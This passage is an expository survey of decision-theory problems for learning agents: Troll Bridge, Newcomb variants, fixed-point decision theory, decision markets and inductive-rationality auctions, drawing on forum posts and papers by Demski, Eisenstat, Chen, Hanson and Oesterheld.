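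The probabilistic rule fails badly in transparent Newcomb, where the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. A perfect predictor fills the large box only if the agent will take that box alone on seeing it full. If the agent kept seeing the large box full, it would one-box every time, and the market's probability that it two-boxes on seeing a full box would eventually fall below ε. The rule would then make the agent two-box, so the predictor would leave the box empty. After a finite number of full boxes, the agent therefore finds the large box empty forever, even if it would have one-boxed without the rule.

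In XOR blackmail, the same rule can lead to the right action for an absurd reason. If disasters are much rarer than exploration, an agent that often paid would receive nearly all its letters in rounds when it was going to pay. The market would then be almost sure that the agent pays when it receives a letter, so the rule would make it refuse.

A random source outside the market would let the agent see full boxes in most rounds of transparent Newcomb. But the agent would never learn what happens if it takes both boxes when the large one is full, because a perfect predictor never lets this happen. If the agent explores by choosing a whole policy before it looks, it can compare one-boxing with two-boxing. But it has to choose the policy before the market's prices reflect what is in the box, so it again needs a suitable early day. It also loses the prize whenever it experiments with two-boxing.

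### The troll under the bridge

Choosing policies early does not help with Troll Bridge, a problem that Sam Eisenstat devised. An agent can cross a bridge, which pays 10, or stay where it is, which pays 0. A troll blows up the bridge, at a cost of 10 to the agent, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as exploration. The agent could simply decide to cross because crossing pays more, and it would be safe. The forum post *Troll Bridge* shows why an agent that believes whatever it can prove will refuse to cross. Let B be the statement "if I cross, the bridge blows up". The agent reasons as follows:

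1. Suppose I can prove B.
2. Suppose I nevertheless cross.
3. Since I believe what I can prove, I expect −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. I therefore did not cross because it looked like the better choice.
4. So I crossed because I was exploring, or because my logic is inconsistent and I can prove anything.
5. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases.
6. Therefore, if B is provable, B is true.
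7. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.

The agent now believes B and stays where it is. The argument works however small the chance that the agent is exploring, so the agent has not weighed that risk. It would stay even if the explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives Eisenstat's original version, which has no troll. One action yields 10 if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent and 0 if they are not, while the other always yields 5. An agent that relies on proofs takes the 5.

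The Löbian argument against crossing may still apply to an agent with limited computation, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources. *Troll Bridge* reports that LIEDT may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, until it discovers the argument and stops. The post omits the proof, and *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* only sketches the proof for agents that choose policies early.

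An ordinary reinforcement learner, which does not reason about proofs, has a different problem with the troll. Suppose it explores in 1% of rounds and crosses in half of those. If it starts out expecting crossing to be bad, it crosses only when it explores, and the bridge blows up every time. If it starts out expecting crossing to be good, nearly all its crossings are deliberate, and the average reward for crossing is about 9.9. Each expectation is accurate for a learner that acts on it, so exploration refutes neither. LIEDT can start out expecting crossing to be good and later stop expecting it. LICDT cannot learn to expect crossing to be good, because it judges crossing only by the rounds in which it explores.

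### Two ways past the troll

The argument fails if the agent can cross despite a proof that crossing is bad. Capping the traders' bets is one way to allow this. In the original design, a trader who has seen a proof can buy any number of shares in the proved statement without risk, and so outbid everyone else. The modified market limits the size of each trade according to the trader's budget and possible losses.

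The designer then adds a rich trader who supports crossing. Suppose a safe crossing has utility 1, an explosion 0 and staying 0.5. The rich trader buys shares in a safe crossing whenever their price drops below about 0.51. The agent therefore keeps crossing, and almost all of these shares pay $1. If a proof of B appeared, the traders who believed it could not outbid the rich trader, so the agent would still cross because crossing looked better. This makes step 3 of the argument false, and Löb's theorem no longer applies.

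This market is not strictly a logical inductor, because some fast-growing betting strategies can exploit its slow response to proofs. Its designer reports that the known theorems about logical inductors still hold. The proof that the agent keeps crossing relies on a plausible but unproved claim about gamblers with unequal fortunes. The designer also has to know in advance that crossing is good, so as to add the right trader. Demski objects in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that this approach improves decisions by making beliefs respond less to logic, without any principle for when to do so.

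Demski's own proposal separates two estimates that are the same in LIEDT. The conditional expectation of crossing is what the agent would expect if it learned that it was going to cross. The counterfactual expectation is what it thinks crossing would lead to, and the agent chooses by it. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes the change as no longer computing counterfactuals from conditionals. A proof of B would lower the conditional expectation to −10, but the counterfactual expectation could stay at 10. The agent would then cross for a good reason, so step 3 fails here too. Since the argument no longer yields a proof of B, both expectations can remain at 10.

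Demski wants the two estimates to agree in practice. He argues that if they differed, someone could offer the agent a set of bets that it would accept and that together would be certain to lose it money. He therefore looks for rules that make the estimates agree in the long run without making them respond in the same way to every proof.

Demski has not found such rules, and Newcomb's problem shows why they are hard to find. Suppose a perfect predictor puts 10 in the opaque box for one-boxers and nothing for two-boxers, and the other box holds 1. An agent that one-boxes and gets 10 may wrongly conclude that it would have got 11 by taking both boxes, when in fact the predictor would have left the opaque box empty. The agent never sees what the other choice would have yielded in that round, so it can keep this belief and go on two-boxing. Demski considers conditional bets that are refunded when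 the agent does not take the action, which would let experience correct the belief. These bets would have to be unaffected by the kind of proof that causes trouble at the bridge, and he does not know how to construct them.

### When exploration gives the right answer

*Musings on Exploration* argues that Troll Bridge is unfair, because the troll attacks the randomised trials that agents need in order to learn what their actions cause. Other trolls could defeat most ways of exploring, for example by blowing up the bridge when an agent crosses mainly to gain information. The post suggests that Thompson sampling might be an exception, since it has no separate exploration step. A commenter replied that Thompson sampling still chooses its beliefs at random, and the author agreed that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever crossing was not the agent's highest-ranked action.

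Demski's definition of a fair problem has two conditions. First, agents that end up with the same probabilities of taking each action must get the same expected payoff from each action. Second, an action must have the same expected payoff whether the agent takes it deliberately or while exploring. Troll Bridge violates the second condition. When both conditions hold, exploration gives accurate estimates of each action's expected payoff under the agent's current policy.

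Those estimates need not lead to the best policy. For example, LIEDT two-boxes in Newcomb's problem with the fallible predictor, even though the problem is fair in this sense. Both agents are guaranteed to find the best action only when the payoff depends on the action alone, as it does with the two bills.

*Musings on Exploration* argues that the troll is a weaker objection to forced exploration than the risk of irreversible mistakes, such as an agent overwriting its own program with random data. A commenter replied that an agent using logical induction can learn mostly from the trials of simpler agents like itself, so any one agent has only a small chance of making such a mistake. The author answered that the standard design still explores forever. The post recommends exploring only when the information seems worth the risk. It accepts that an agent with a dogmatic prior might then never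 explore, and suggests that such an agent first let a human decide about actions it fears.

Fair problems can also have several stable policies, as in the earlier coordination game against a copy. If the copy draws its action from the market's probabilities for the agent's action, two agents with the same program can settle on different actions, depending on which traders start with the most wealth.

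## Agents that choose among their own self-fulfilling beliefs

An agent that knew all of its self-fulfilling beliefs in advance could adopt the one with the best outcome. The philosopher Hilary Greaves described a simple case in 2013. Bob is about to leap across a chasm. Confidence helps him, and his chance of success equals the probability he assigns to it. If he is 30% confident, he has a 30% chance, and if he is certain of success, he will make it.

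Every probability from 0 to 1 is a fixed point here, so Bob cannot use calibration to choose what to believe. Squared error only narrows the choice to the two extremes. Its average is p(1 − p), which is zero whether he is certain that he will fall or certain that he will succeed. Greaves also considered a method of repeated correction, much like the newspaper's, but it would leave Bob with whatever confidence he started with.

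In another of Greaves's cases, Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague embezzled money. The colleague, who predicts her beliefs very reliably, may have scrambled some files, and the chance that he did equals his prediction of how strongly she believes him guilty. Suppose the files contain ten statements, all true unless he scrambled them, in which case each is equally likely to be true or false. If Charlie is certain of his guilt, her squared errors on the ten statements add up to 2.5. If she could convince herself that he was innocent, her error would be 1 on his guilt and zero on the files. Minimising her total error would therefore require her to believe him innocent despite conclusive evidence of his guilt.

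### Fixed-point decision theory

FixDT, or fixed-point decision theory, avoids both problems. Abram Demski credits the name to Scott Garrabrant, and the ideas to Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, himself and several others. The agent starts with a map g, which is its own estimate of the prediction map f. For any probabilities the agent might adopt, g gives the probabilities that it thinks would then hold. Two constraints determine what it believes:

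- The epistemic constraint allows only fixed points of g, where g(p) = p.
- The instrumental constraint selects the fixed point with the highest expected utility.

Bob therefore becomes certain that he will succeed. Charlie believes her colleague is guilty because he is guilty whatever she believes, so no other belief about him is a fixed point. A newspaper that knows the bank-run map and wants few runs prints 0.1, whatever prediction it started from. Schwarz's rule works in much the same way, but it chooses among ratifiable options instead of beliefs.

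Demski suggests requiring g to be continuous, so that a fixed point always exists. No probability is accurate for the statement "the agent gives this statement a probability below ½", as in the earlier rescue example. But if g falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51, then ½ is a fixed point. Demski interprets continuity as a limit on how precisely the agent knows its own beliefs.

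### Actions as beliefs

FixDT can also replace ordinary decisions. Suppose an engineer wires a robot's motor to start when the robot is confident enough that the motor will start. "The motor will start" and "the motor will stay off" are then both self-fulfilling, and the robot controls the motor by choosing which to believe. It needs no separate list of actions, because an action is a part of the world that responds to its beliefs. Demski compares fingers typing what their owner expects to troops going where their general expects.

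*On decision-prediction fixed points*, a forum post, describes something similar in people. Those who think they are competent believe they can improve, which encourages them to do so, while those who think they are incompetent may give up and get worse. Both beliefs are true of the people who hold them. The post suggests that an agent's real decision is which of these self-fulfilling beliefs to adopt.

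The same idea could support cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that thinks another player's probability of cooperating always equals its own can choose the fixed point where both cooperate. But two agents that think their choices are unconnected will both defect, and will see nothing that contradicts that belief. Demski knows of no learning process that reliably leads agents to the more useful belief.

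### How a false hypothesis can hide the good fixed point

The robot has to learn what its beliefs control, unless its designers tell it. Demski doubts that FixDT agents can learn this in general, though he only sketches the difficulty and does not prove that learning it is impossible. His argument concerns an agent that has several hypotheses, one of which is true, and averages their maps, weighting each hypothesis by its past success.

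The bank run can serve as an example. One hypothesis is the true map f. The other is false, and moves every forecast halfway towards the bad fixed point:

h(p) = ½p + ½(0.9).

The agent's own map g is a weighted average of f and h. The agent adopts the fixed point of g that it expects to lead to the fewest runs.

| Weight of the false hypothesis | Fixed points of the agent's map | Forecast it adopts | Share of banks that then suffer runs |
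|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.19, 0.51, 0.90 | 0.19 | 15% |
| 15% | 0.29, 0.41, 0.90 | 0.29 | 24% |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 90% |

If the false hypothesis starts with a weight of 10%, the agent soon learns the truth. When the agent adopts a forecast of 0.19, the false hypothesis predicts runs at 55% of banks and the true one predicts runs at 15%. After about ten towns, the false hypothesis's weight has usually fallen below 1%, and the agent's forecast moves to 0.1.

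Once the weight exceeds about 16%, the two lower fixed points disappear from the agent's map, so the agent has to adopt 0.9. At that point both hypotheses predict runs at 90% of banks. Because the hypotheses are equally accurate there, their weights never change, however many towns the agent observes.

The agent falsely believes that 0.1 would not come true, and a few weeks at 0.1 would refute this. The agent keeps the belief because it leads the agent to adopt 0.9, which does come true. A weight of only 16% on this false hypothesis is enough to deter the agent from experimenting, whereas the dogmatic prior from earlier needed about 99% confidence in hell.

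Exploration does not help an agent that keeps to the epistemic constraint, because it can try only the fixed points it already believes in. A newspaper can print 0.1 as an experiment while privately expecting a different figure. A FixDT agent acts through its beliefs, so to test 0.1 it would have to believe that 10% of banks will suffer runs even though its own map, at a weight of 20%, gives 18%.

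### Why repelling fixed points are harder to learn

Attracting fixed points are easier to learn because a forecast near one leads to outcomes that are even closer to it. If the agent's forecast is 0.15, runs happen at about 12.5% of banks, so hypotheses that were pulling the forecast down towards 0.1 gain weight. Near the repelling point at 0.6, outcomes are farther from the fixed point than the forecast is. A forecast of 0.65 leads to runs at 66% of banks, so hypotheses that were correctly pulling it towards 0.6 lose weight.

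This matters because good fixed points are not always attracting. Whether they are depends on how the world responds. Suppose a robot's motor starts with probability 3p² − 2p³ when the robot gives starting a probability of p. A robot that is 90% confident finds that the motor starts 97% of the time, so it becomes more confident. If the motor instead starts with probability 2p − 3p² + 2p³, a robot that is 90% confident sees it start only 83% of the time. Both motors have fixed points at 0, ½ and 1, but the robot can learn to turn the first motor on or off, while experience with the second keeps moving its confidence back towards ½.

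Engineers could build motors that are easy to learn, such as one that reads the robot's probabilities and shifts them towards whatever works best before acting on them. Demski objects that the motor would then have to make part of the decision. In the extreme case, the motor chooses the best action given the robot's beliefs, which is ordinary decision theory again.

### Replies to the learning objection

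One commenter saw nothing wrong with restricting FixDT to attracting fixed points, and sketched how an agent could learn what it controls. Suppose the agent sees two lamps. It knows that it controls one and that the other lights up at random half the time, but it doesn't know which is which. The lamp it controls lights up whenever the agent's probability for that lamp is above 50%. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to control either lamp, it can consistently believe that each has a 75% chance of lighting up. The lamp it controls then lights up every time, while the other stays dark about half the time. The first time a lamp stays dark, the agent learns that it controls the other one.

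This works because the useful fixed point remains under each hypothesis. In the bank-run example, 0.1 is also attracting, but the agent never gets close enough to be drawn to it. Restricting the agent to attracting points therefore solves only part of the problem.

Another commenter argued that every learner misses some opportunities. For example, if a handstand under a full moon with a burning banknote between one's toes created utopia, nobody would ever find out, and few people would blame their decision theory. Demski accepted the comparison. He regards the difficulty as "just the way it is", and thinks it counts against FixDT only in the sense that a theory without it would be better.

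The same commenter proposed a way to find repelling fixed points by exploring around them. A forecast of 0.5 leads to slightly fewer runs than predicted, and a forecast of 0.7 leads to slightly more. If f is continuous, there must be a fixed point in between, and the agent can narrow the range by testing forecasts within it. Even an agent that tries only forecasts it believes are fixed points can learn from each one about nearby forecasts, as the agent with a weight of 10% does when it moves from 0.19 to 0.1. But with a weight of 20%, there is only one fixed point to learn from.

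Demski treats hypotheses as traders in a market, as in logical induction. He replied that a hypothesis could keep the agent at a repelling point only if it specified the point's exact location and had enough wealth to hold the agent there. It would make no profit on average, so it would eventually go broke. The commenter answered that once the agent is at a true fixed point, hypotheses that imply otherwise make wrong predictions and should lose.

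Whether a true hypothesis gains influence over a false one seems to depend on how the agent rewards hypotheses. Suppose the agent's belief that an event has probability 0.6 makes that the true probability, and a false hypothesis gives it 0.7. If the agent scores each hypothesis on its own forecast, the false one has an expected squared error of 0.25, against 0.24 for the true one, and gradually loses weight. If hypotheses instead trade shares in the event at the agent's price of 60 cents, each share is worth 60 cents on average, so no hypothesis gains or loses in the long run. In that case, Demski is right that holding the price there earns nothing.

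### Biasing forecasts towards success

Demski also considers an idea from active inference, a theory in which agents act by expecting success. He imagines a news network that forecasts how many banks will suffer runs. It publishes only forecasts it believes, and chooses the best one when several would come true. But runs exceed its forecasts by about 5%, so each time it honestly corrects its forecast, more runs follow. If the network starts by forecasting runs at 2% of banks and publishes each week's result as the next week's forecast, the forecast reaches 10% after about 33 weeks.

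The executives therefore tell reporters to publish 10% less than their honest estimate. Runs then fall by 5.5% a week, since 0.9 × 1.05 is 0.945, and the fixed point at zero changes from repelling to attracting. But the reporters no longer publish what they believe. Viewers may also notice the bias and correct for it, in which case runs grow by 5% a week again. Demski concludes that the method will work in some situations and fail in many others.

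### Blocking an option with bets that never pay out

The false hypothesis that hides 0.1 resembles the rich trader who kept an agent from taking a $10 bill by betting that taking it would turn out badly. Both prevent the test that would prove them wrong. Decision markets have the same problem. In these markets, traders forecast what would happen under each option, and a decision maker picks the option with the best forecast. In Robin Hanson's original 1999 proposal, the market refunds all bets on rejected options.

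*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader can profit by lying. In its example, a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever is more likely to make a profit. The market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that the chance for solar is only 1/3. The market pays traders for improving its forecasts, as measured by a form of squared error.

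If this trader honestly lowers the estimate for solar to 1/3, the company chooses wind, so the market never scores the correction and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar, and the trader earns an average of 2/9 for the correction. The market never scores the lie about wind, and the company has a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5.

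### What random decisions cost

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can give traders a strict incentive for honesty only if every option has a positive probability of being chosen. Suppose two traders disagree only about an option that has no chance of being chosen. Both traders then expect the same score from any given report, so the market cannot make honesty strictly best for both.

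Random choice is enough if the market also divides each score by the probability of the option chosen. Suppose the company picks the option with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The honest trader's correction to solar is scored in only a tenth of cases, but the score is multiplied by ten, so it earns 2/9 on average. The liar also earns 2/9 for solar but loses 0.32 on average for the false claim about wind. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If any question might be marked, and those less likely to be marked carry more weight, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

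The drawback is that the company sometimes takes an option it knows to be worse. The loss is small when the options are almost equally good. Choosing solar 10% of the time lowers the chance of profit by less than one percentage point. The company can also make the probability of a bad option as small as it likes, but the scores then become very uneven. At a probability of 0.1%, the market has to multiply the score by 1,000 when the company takes that option.

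A newspaper could use the same method to get honest forecasts of how readers would respond to 0.1 and to 0.9. If it printed 0.9 in one town out of a hundred and 0.1 in the rest, it would cause an average of 0.8 more runs per hundred towns than if it printed 0.1 everywhere. Even a rare random choice may be unacceptable if it could cause an irreversible disaster. If experts doubt that the decision maker would ever choose the dangerous option, they have no reason to forecast its effects honestly.

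In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests a less harmful form of randomisation, in which a government that uses decision markets randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise adopt. This gives good estimates of what happens without those changes, and skipping a promising change usually does less harm than adopting a bad one. But it would not stop a trader from blocking a good proposal, because the government would still never adopt proposals that look bad.

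A decision maker who only wants to know what to do does not need to randomise. Chen and colleagues show that payments can motivate a single expert to recommend the option with the highest expected value. For example, if the company gave the expert a small share of its profits, the expert would recommend wind, but would have no incentive to describe solar's prospects accurately.

### Letting hypotheses bid for decisions

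Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, take a different approach, which tests options without requiring random choices. Their agent faces a series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. It considers a large set of hypotheses, such as all those that a fast enough program can compute. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent also states the reward it expects. It counts as rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

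- In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent follows its recommendation in some rounds, and the hypothesis falls short of its promises there by a total that grows without limit.

An agent can meet these conditions by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all of its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid, and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose money, but a small allowance lets them bid again later. In one version, the i-th hypothesis receives an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, while the total paid out per round shrinks to zero.

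Suppose the agent chooses between a $5 bill, with a reward of 0.5, and a $10 bill, with a reward of 1. A hypothesis that predicts a bad outcome from taking the $10 cannot block that choice with a refundable bet. To keep the agent on the $5, it would have to outbid another hypothesis that promises 1 for the $10. It would lose about 0.5 each time it did this, until it ran out of money.

The auction can be extremely slow. If the first hypothesis on the list recommends the $5 and the fifth recommends the $10, the fifth needs about 150,000 rounds to save enough to win. If the hypothesis that recommends the $10 is tenth instead, it needs about 3×10²¹ rounds. After winning once, the better hypothesis can afford to keep winning.

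Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some easily identified option always yields at least a certain reward when the agent takes it, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least that high. They prove a similar result for options with random rewards. So the agent learns to one-box in Newcomb's problem if the opaque box is full whenever it one-boxes. The theorem does not cover Bell and colleagues' version, in which an agent that rarely one-boxes usually finds the box empty when it does.

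They also object to requiring rational agents to randomise. In one of their examples, the first option gives a reward of ½. The second would give 1 if the agent's program chose the first, and gives 0 otherwise, so an agent that takes it always gets 0. Their agent learns to take the first option. The usual standard for bandit learners also counts the reward the rejected option would have given, and they show that meeting this standard can require an agent to accept lower rewards.

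Demski thinks this approach may be the best remedy for untested options, but has no specific proposal for combining it with FixDT. The auction rewards good outcomes and does not require accurate beliefs. A newspaper that used it to minimise bank runs would eventually print a forecast of about 1%, because runs would then happen at 8.1% of banks, compared with 10% after an accurate forecast.

When two such agents play each other, the theory guarantees each only the reward it could get no matter what the other did. Almost any outcome that gives both more than this is possible. The two friends from earlier could settle on the café, the park or a mixture of the two. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents can learn to cooperate almost all the time, even though each cares only about the current round. For example, if both happen to test defection in the same rounds, each finds that defecting earns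 a reward of 0.2, less than the 0.5 from cooperating. If they tested it in different rounds, each would find that defecting earns 0.8.
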